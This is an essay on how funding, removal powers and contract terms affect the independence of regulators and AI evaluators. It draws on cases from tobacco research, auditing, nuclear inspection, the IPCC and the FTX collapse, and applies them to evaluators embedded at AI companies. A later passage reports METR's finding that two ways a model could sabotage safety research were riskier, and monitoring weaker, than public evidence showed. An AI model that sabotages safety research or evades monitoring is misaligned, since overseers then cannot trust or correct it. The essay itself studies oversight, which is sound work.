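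None of this proves that the board has become lenient. A new chair may sincerely think that its rules were too expensive, and it is fair to question high salaries at a regulator. The levy kept bringing in money from the companies, but it didn't determine who would spend it or how strict they would be. New York's levy on AI developers will have the same limit, because the governor's administration will choose the people who run DIGIT.

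### The power to dismiss

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court made it much harder for Congress to protect the leaders of American agencies from removal by the president. In March 2025, Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The law allowed him to remove her only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". The administration alleged none of these and told her that her continued service was "inconsistent with [the Trump] Administration's priorities", as quoted in NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

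The Court sided with Trump, six to three, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners, and by extension the members of many similar bodies, from dismissal without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the reasoning. The Constitution gives "the executive power" to the President alone, so anyone who exercises part of it must answer to the President. The majority held that the President must therefore be able to dismiss them at will. An agency exercises executive power when it makes binding rules for private parties, decides their cases internally or sues them in the government's name.

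Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent argued that the decision unsettled more than a century of law and would upset bodies that Congress had designed to rely on nonpartisan expertise. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists the SEC among them. If the President can remove SEC commissioners at will, he can also easily influence the audit board's members through the SEC's power over the board. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the paper that the ruling was so broad it could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The Court left open whether a president can directly remove lower officials whom an agency's head appoints.

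The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". Trump had tried to dismiss a governor, Lisa Cook, and the Court found that the administration hadn't let her argue her case. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow.

The two decisions allow a rough comparison between the Fed and the CFPB, which share a funding source. Fed governors have long terms and protection from dismissal. The CFPB's director lost that protection in 2020, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law v. CFPB* that the President could remove a single director at will. Trump tried to remove one of the seven Fed governors and failed. At the CFPB, he replaced the head within weeks, and the new head tried to run the bureau out of money. The comparison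 is imperfect because investors would panic over an attack on the Fed but hardly notice one on the CFPB. Still, the source of their funds can't explain why the two were treated differently.

| Body | Main source of money | Who can remove its leaders | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Annual appropriation | A board of members of Congress | Lost its money and closed in 1995, with its leaders in place |
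| US AI centre | Annual appropriation | The administration | Kept its money, lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing |
| FTC | Appropriations and fees | The President, at will | Kept its money and lost a commissioner over the President's priorities |
| CFPB | The Federal Reserve | The President, at will | Lost nearly half its maximum funding, and its acting head nearly closed it |
| PCAOB | Levy on listed companies and brokers | The SEC, at will | Kept its levy, with a smaller budget and a new board |
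| Federal Reserve | Its own income | The President, only for cause | Kept its money and the governor Trump tried to dismiss |

Politicians replaced leaders under every kind of funding in the table, except where the law or the Constitution prevented it. They cut off funding less often, but doing so was harder to reverse. A body can recover from a bad director when the next president appoints a better one, but once it closes, its staff find other jobs.

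An AI regulator that could license or fine developers would clearly exercise executive power, so Congress probably couldn't protect its leaders from dismissal. There is a better argument for protecting the leaders of a body that only tests models and publishes the results, because such a body coerces no one. But the Court declined to define the limits of executive power, so nobody can be confident about this. The ruling makes no difference to the April firing of the US centre's director, who had no special legal protection and was dismissed two months before the decision.

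Congress could still require the Senate to confirm more officials, set a minimum number of members for a commission to act, or require more than a simple majority for its decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Each option limits what the President's appointees can do, but it can also leave them unable to act. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to publish a warning, any two members could block it.

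### When one country or one donor leaves

A single government can't dismiss the leaders of an international panel, but it can stop funding the panel. The United States, usually the largest contributor to the trust fund of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), has done this twice. It had been giving about $2 million a year when Trump first took office, and it gave nothing in 2017. That November, President Emmanuel Macron of France promised that Europe would cover the gap, and Britain and others increased their contributions. The panel published its report on 1.5°C of warming, one of its most influential, in October 2018. It also completed its full assessment, though the pandemic disrupted the schedule far more than the loss of US money did.

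The second break has been more thorough. In February 2025 the administration kept American officials away from a planning meeting in Hangzhou, and NASA ended a contract for staff who supported one of the panel's three working groups. Katherine Calvin, an American scientist, co-chaired that group. The US formally announced its withdrawal in January 2026, as one of 66 international bodies it was leaving.

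The panel lost a voluntary contribution that it may have hoped for but was not owed. Any rich government could easily replace the two million dollars. Experienced staff are harder to replace at short notice, and the fund's accounts never recorded them as American contributions. American scientists can still write for the panel, and a group of US universities organised to nominate them when the government wouldn't. But the US government has given up its role in approving the summaries, so it has less influence over a text it dislikes.

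The IPCC is probably the best international example of a body whose judgment survived a change of government. The US exit from the World Health Organization did far more damage, because the WHO depended on American money for much more of its work than the IPCC did. The IPCC has had nearly 40 years to gain supporters, and almost 200 governments belong to it. The UN's scientific panel on AI has four named donors, and its founding resolution comes up for review in 2027, so it would be unwise to assume that someone would rescue it as quickly as the IPCC was rescued.

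A body can lose a private donor without any change of government. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched a charitable programme called the Future Fund in February 2022, with AI risk among its main interests. By September the fund had committed about $160 million. In November, FTX ran out of money to repay its customers. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably not honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

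Some organisations also had to consider whether to return money they had already received. American bankruptcy law can let the people winding up a failed company recover gifts it made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, so that creditors get a larger share. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, had received $1.25 million from FTX's foundation. It announced within weeks that it would return the money because it believed this morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The Center for AI Safety had received about $6.5 million, and FTX's new managers went to court in 2023 for information about it. Effective Ventures, a group of effective altruism charities, agreed to pay back nearly $27 million.

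If a donor collapses, an evaluator can lose more than its next grant. Suppose an evaluator spends $3 million a year, a third of it from one donor. If the donor collapses, the evaluator loses $1 million of next year's income. If it must also repay last year's grant, which it has already spent on salaries, it has to find $2 million, two-thirds of its annual budget. When Congress cancels an agency's appropriation, it can't normally also demand the return of what the agency properly spent last year.

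The Alignment Research Center survived because it had other donors. FTX's collapse ended these grants within a week, whereas a hostile Congress took most of a year to end the OTA's funding. The collapse had nothing to do with anyone's findings, so it offers no evidence about a donor's influence.

### Famous closures and ordinary survival

People remember the OTA because Congress closed it. They are much less likely to remember an advisory office that has produced dull, competent reports for 40 years, or one that quietly lost half its staff. A list of famous cases therefore makes bodies look more fragile than they are, and leaves out many of the smaller losses.

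*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that by 1997 the US government had ended 62% of the agencies created from 1946 onwards, and that changes in political control were one of the main causes. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) found a much higher survival rate, with 148 of 175 US government organisations (85%) that existed in 1923 still there in 1973, but it missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973.

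Young agencies may simply be more fragile than those that had already lasted until 1923, and Lewis's figure is more relevant to AI institutes, which are all young. Neither count isolates evaluators or measures whether surviving agencies kept their independent judgment. The answer also depends on what counts as the same body. If each new name counts as a new agency, the US AI centre has already ended twice.

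The CFPB, the PCAOB, the FTC, the AI centre and the climate panel are funded differently, but all of these recent American cases involve the same president in the same two years. Trump has tested the limits of his power over agencies much harder than most of his predecessors did. Six bodies that survived six different governments would be better evidence about the effect of funding. The AI institutes in London and Washington have each been through one change of governing party so far.

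## Can rules separate payment from control?

When President Trump tried to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor, she kept her job because of a rule about dismissals, and the source of the Fed's money had little to do with it. Some people think rules can similarly protect AI evaluators. They would let almost anyone fund an evaluator, including the developer, as long as someone other than the funder picks the evaluator and the evaluator controls what it publishes. Others expect the rules to weaken over time, because the funder wants a mild report every year, while the people who enforce the rules change jobs, grant exceptions and get tired of arguing.

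Each side can point to a research body that an industry paid for.

### Tobacco money and car money

In January 1954, soon after experiments had shown that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, American cigarette companies placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to pay for independent research on smoking and health. The body they set up, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, gave scientists roughly $300 million over four decades.

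The council had some of the right rules, including review of ordinary grant applications by a board of outside scientists. Many of the researchers it paid were honest. When K. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed the council's grantees in 1989, more than 90% of those who replied believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal, diseases.

But the companies controlled other parts of the council's work. Many grants funded basic research on how cancer develops, which provided little evidence about cigarettes. The scientific board never reviewed a second stream of money, for "special projects". In *Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's External Research Program* (1995), Lisa Bero and colleagues used leaked company documents to show that industry lawyers chose projects for their value in lawsuits and politics. Freddy Homburger, who exposed hamsters to smoke for the council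 in the 1970s, later said that its representatives had pressed him not to call the animals' growths cancer. The companies agreed to close the council in 1998, when they settled lawsuits brought by American states.

The Health Effects Institute, an air pollution body that carmakers help fund, has a much better record. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered fired.

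The institute's hardest test came after the EPA set its first limits on fine particles in 1997, relying heavily on two studies. One had followed about 8,000 people in six American cities and found a death rate 26% higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest. Industry groups, including carmakers, doubted the finding and demanded the raw data. The Harvard researchers had promised the participants confidentiality, so they gave the data to the institute instead. A new team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa reworked the analysis and reported in 2000 that the death rate was 28% higher.

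The institute has also published corrections that suited carmakers. In 2002, researchers on its large study of American cities found that a default setting in their software had inflated their results. Their estimate of the extra daily deaths from particles fell by a third to a half, depending on the method.

| | Council for Tobacco Research | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Tobacco executives, advised by outside scientists | People from outside the industry and the EPA |
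| Choice of studies | Outside scientists for ordinary grants, industry lawyers for special projects | A committee of outside scientists |
| Publication | Free for ordinary grants, but the council controlled some contract research | The institute publishes all results, with comments from a second committee that didn't choose the study |
| Money | Cigarette companies only | About half from carmakers and half from the EPA for its main programme |

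The matching public money probably did the most to keep the other rules in place. Carmakers and the EPA usually want opposite results, so a biased report would please one funder and anger the other. An AI fund pooled from five developers would have more funders, but their interests wouldn't conflict in this way, since none of the five wants a finding that frontier models are too dangerous to release. A government could provide the opposing interest by matching the developers' money, but a government that sees its AI companies as national champions may want the same results they do.

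Two cases aren't enough to show that the rules alone explain the different outcomes. Carmakers could respond to bad news by selling cleaner cars, while cigarette companies had no harmless cigarette to sell and so had much more to lose from the truth.

The public half of the institute's funding is also its weak point in 2026, because it comes through the EPA, where political priorities now influence research. If the EPA stopped paying, the institute could shrink its main programme by about half, or it could ask carmakers to make up the difference and lose the funding arrangement that made people trust it.

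### Choosing the evaluator

The Gujarat experiment provides the best evidence for taking the choice of evaluator away from the company, though it tested random assignment together with other reforms. The United States nearly tried this for credit ratings.

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a plan by Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican. A new board with an investor majority would have assigned a credit rating agency to give the first rating to each complex security, such as a bundle of mortgages. The borrower would still have paid, but it couldn't have shopped around for that first rating. The board could have sent more work to agencies whose ratings proved accurate.

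The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC reported in December 2012 without recommending the plan, held a public discussion in May 2013, and never adopted an assignment system. Opponents had argued that a rating agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors might assume the government had approved an assigned rating. A borrower could also have bought extra ratings from friendlier agencies and advertised those.

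The first objection is a good one, but back-checks and accuracy bonuses like those used in Gujarat would partly answer it. An AI board could also refuse to assign work to evaluators whose tests other teams couldn't repeat.

The American plan failed mostly because Congress left the decision to a regulator that had other options and faced strong opposition. Supporters of assignment for AI would be wise to write it into the statute. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends a milder approach, in which evaluators are accredited and brokers match them with AI companies. A broker helps a small evaluator find work, but a developer can turn down the match. The proposed Tech Policy Press fund would go further and choose the assessors itself.

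### Fee caps, rotation and other business

The international code of ethics for accountants limits how much an audit firm can depend on one client's fees. If a client of public importance provides more than 15% of the firm's fees for two years in a row, someone outside the firm must review the audit before the firm gives its opinion. If the fees stay above 15% for five years, the firm normally has to give up the client.

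The 15% figure is a convention, and the studies of auditors' going concern warnings give it little support. But a cap may be more useful for AI evaluators, who have less reason than auditors to fear a lawsuit.

A 15% cap would also be harder to meet. An evaluator would need at least seven payers, and there are perhaps half a dozen large AI developers. If five of them each paid the maximum, the evaluator would still have to find a quarter of its income elsewhere. The cap would therefore push evaluators towards pooled funds, government contracts or donors. It ought to cover donors too, since an evaluator that relies on one foundation for most of its budget has much the same problem as one that relies on one client.

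The evidence for rotating evaluators between companies is fairly weak. Gujarat's ordinary system already limited an audit firm to three years at a plant, but the false readings still happened. An auditor that leaves one plant needs another to hire it, and the next plant can find out how the auditor treated the last one. Rotation makes more sense when someone other than the companies assigns the evaluators.

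Mandatory rotation also loses knowledge that evaluators have built up. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms regularly since 1975. Mara Cameran and colleagues found in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015) that audited earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than later in an auditor's tenure. An AI evaluator that spent six months learning a developer's training systems would lose much of the benefit if it had to leave after two years. Rotating individual staff, as American audit firms do with the partner in charge of an audit after five years, would lose less.

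Accenture is large enough to pass any plausible fee cap. A ban on other business with the client would disqualify it, since it is also one of Anthropic's biggest customers and a sales partner. Auditing shows both the use and the limits of such a ban. Three of the four largest audit firms sold or spun off their main consulting businesses between 2000 and 2002, as regulators and then Congress turned against firms doing both, but they later built new ones. The law still stops them from selling most consulting to the companies they audit, but audit now brings in less than half of the revenue at each of the four. A partner who annoys an audit client may therefore be annoying a future consulting customer. The pessimists are right about that risk, although the legal ban has lasted for more than 20 years.

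### Who decides what readers see

A payer that can block a report has little need to influence the evaluator's judgement. In 1987 Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare the thyroid drug Synthroid with cheaper versions for the company that sold it. Her contract barred her from publishing without the company's consent. She found that the drugs were equivalent and that using the cheaper versions could save American patients $356 million a year. The company objected, and she withdrew her paper in 1995, shortly before a leading medical journal was due to print it. The paper appeared in 1997, after publicity and pressure from the government.

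Contracts like that were common. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues examined 44 Danish trial protocols from 1994 and 1995 in *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (2006). In half of them, the company owned the data, had the right to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published papers mentioned any restriction on publication.

Anthropic has at least made its terms public. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the three levels of access that the company announced in October. Evaluators at the first level see what a narrow study requires and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second level, they see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can demand that they remove information in certain categories, but they can say publicly whether they thought a removal was justified. METR's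 embedded team is at the third level, with access close to an employee's and the same publication rights as at the second level.

The categories must be fairly clear to protect Anthropic and narrow to protect readers. Anthropic makes the final decision about what falls into them. METR has a useful right to state what access it actually got and to object to a cut, but it can't reveal what was cut.

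METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, written under older terms, shows some of what redaction can conceal. METR recommended that Anthropic release four facts the company had removed from the public version. The private version included examples of worrying model behaviour and of how the company's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought that two ways a model could sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public evidence suggested.

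Buck, who works at the safety group Redwood Research, calls it "evidence-laundering" when an evaluator publishes a conclusion based on private facts without disclosing them. He doesn't mean this as an insult, and it can be the only way to tell the public anything. But the public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the developer, so the rules on payment and conflicts of interest matter more.

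Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November assessment. White (2026), writing for Anthropic on 4 December, refused because the details could help other developers go faster, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. His request is sensible. Commercial secrecy is a good reason not to publish a passage, but a much weaker reason to keep it from every public official. A committee that could read the evidence in private could tell the public whether it supported METR's conclusions, without giving anything to Anthropic's rivals.

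### What disclosure does

Disclosure is the cheapest rule to implement and the one payers accept most easily, but it doesn't always improve advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins after getting a suggestion from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20, and about $24 when they had to disclose this incentive. The guessers discounted the advice a little, but not enough to offset the bias.

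The advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate after disclosing their conflict of interest, or they may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice. Estimating the value of coins in a jar is very different from evaluating a frontier model, and evaluators have reputations to protect, unlike students in an experiment. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that disclosing conflicts of interest fixes them.

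Disclosure of a conflict of interest works better when it triggers restrictions. Bak-Coleman compares the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard with the rules of two American heart associations. Under the associations' rules, a guideline panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so.

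Goodfire is a case where this could matter. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI made it an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would leave readers to decide how significant it is. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. But an unfavorable report on OpenAI could help Anthropic, and close access to OpenAI's models is valuable to any rival, so OpenAI has its own reasons to want a stronger rule.

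### Embedded evaluators and resident inspectors

Bak-Coleman thinks the idea of embedded evaluators comes from nuclear power, while Anthropic compares them to bank examiners. In both industries a public agency sends its own employees to work inside private companies.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspector program is a clear example of rules that separate payment from control. The commission has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, usually two or more at each site. Industry fees cover most of the cost, but the plant's owner can't choose, refuse or dismiss an inspector. Inspectors can go almost anywhere in the plant without notice. They can't own shares in the companies they inspect, and they normally have to move to another site after seven years.

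Gyges objects that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has inside the company. METR's six staff work there under a contract that Anthropic calls enforceable, but when it ends, Anthropic could decline to renew METR's access without breaking any law, and would mostly suffer embarrassment. A nuclear plant operator that locked out its resident NRC inspector would be breaking the law and could lose its licence. The inspector's position is therefore more secure, even though METR refuses Anthropic's cash and so is more financially independent of the company it oversees than the inspector is.

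Even secure inspectors can be lenient. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of steel to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had been on site for years while the hole grew. The agency had wanted similar plants to shut down for checks by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency did so in large part because it wanted to reduce the financial cost to the owner.

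Nobody at the NRC stood to lose a fee over it, but officials still seem to have taken on the owner's view of what was reasonable, which is the danger of working closely with any company. David Beim found the same problem in a 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whose examiners worked inside the largest banks and didn't depend on them for pay. One person told him they had seen capture begin within three weeks. A seven-year limit doesn't help much if capture happens that fast. A second team outside the company, which reads the evidence but has no regular contact with the people who produced it, would probably help more.

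### The standards now being written for AI

Evaluators have written the most detailed terms so far. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), appeared on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. It says that AI companies shouldn't own or govern embedded evaluators or have "other significant commercial business" with them, and that no payment should depend on what an evaluator finds. Companies could redact reports only temporarily, to protect things like customers' data and public safety. Evaluators should also have the kind of access a company gives its highly privileged employees, legal protection against retaliation, and funding they can count on after an unflattering report.

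Accenture doesn't seem to meet the condition on other business. Anthropic's own test is looser because it covers only equity and dependence, so a large firm that sells Anthropic's products could pass. Anthropic's publication terms, as 春夏冬 describes them, also set categories of material that can be redacted, with no end date. A rule that released most of the redacted evidence after, say, two years would protect Anthropic's lead while it still had value and let outsiders check METR's judgement later.

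More than 200 people have now signed the letter, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and is also one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Assessors know where companies can obstruct their work, so it makes sense for them to draft the terms. But they are less likely to be strict about their own donors and friendships, where Bak-Coleman finds most of the gaps.

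Evaluators are also trying to standardise their work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove and report on publicly. Readers could see which claims the evaluator had left untested, so it would be harder for an evaluator to be lenient unnoticed. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit limited in time to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Readers could then distinguish a six-week review from a year of work inside the company, even if both reached the same conclusion.

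All of this is voluntary. An independence standard with legal weight is most likely to come from the EU. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to use independent external evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions. The European AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, tentatively set for 15 July, on how independent and how qualified these evaluators should be. The workshop's scope was limited to evaluators that developers engage themselves, and excluded the experts whom the European Commission can appoint for its own evaluations.

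One of the code's exceptions applies when a company has searched for a qualified independent evaluator and can't find one. If the AI Office adopted every condition in the Forum's letter, plus a 15% cap, very few organisations might qualify, and developers could then use the exception. If it accepted anyone without shares in the developer, the word "independent" would mean little. The office could start with a loose definition and tighten it on published dates, which would give evaluators time to find other income.

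None of these documents settles who should pay. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has given itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

### Surviving the loss of a payer

The Forum's condition on funding after an unflattering report is the hardest to meet by contract, because few payers will promise to keep paying indefinitely. An evaluator can protect itself by keeping money in reserve in case a payer leaves.

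Suppose an evaluator spends $20 million a year and gets 60% of it, or $12 million, from one payer. The payer leaves after a harsh report. The evaluator keeps all its staff and replaces the lost income evenly over 18 months. It is short by $1 million a month at the start, by half that after nine months, and by nothing at the end. The average shortfall is $500,000 a month for 18 months, so it needs $9 million:

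*reserve = ½ × yearly income lost × years needed to replace it = ½ × $12 million × 1.5 = $9 million*

If the new money arrived all at once at the end of the 18 months, the evaluator would need a reserve of $18 million. If it had kept its largest payer to 15% of its budget, it would have lost $3 million a year, and a reserve of $2.25 million would have been enough. A larger reserve can therefore partly substitute for a cap when an evaluator can't find the seven payers that a 15% cap requires.

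An evaluator that set aside 5% of its budget each year would need nine years to build a $9 million reserve, and most AI evaluators haven't existed that long. A donor could provide the reserve in one grant, though many donors would rather fund research than leave money in a bank. They might reconsider if they saw the reserve as a way for the evaluator to afford losing a client. The reserve should come without conditions, and it shouldn't come from the evaluator's largest payer if that payer can ask for the money back.

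A reserve can pay an evaluator's salaries, but it can't secure access to an unreleased model. An evaluator that does all its work inside developers could have $9 million in the bank and still be unable to test anything if they withdrew access. Buck says that being cut off by AI companies would be "a bummer" for Redwood but wouldn't threaten its existence, because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with them. Other evaluators could reduce their dependence by keeping some of their staff on models that anyone can use. For tests that have to happen before release, evaluators would need a legal right of entry to be in the position of a resident inspector.
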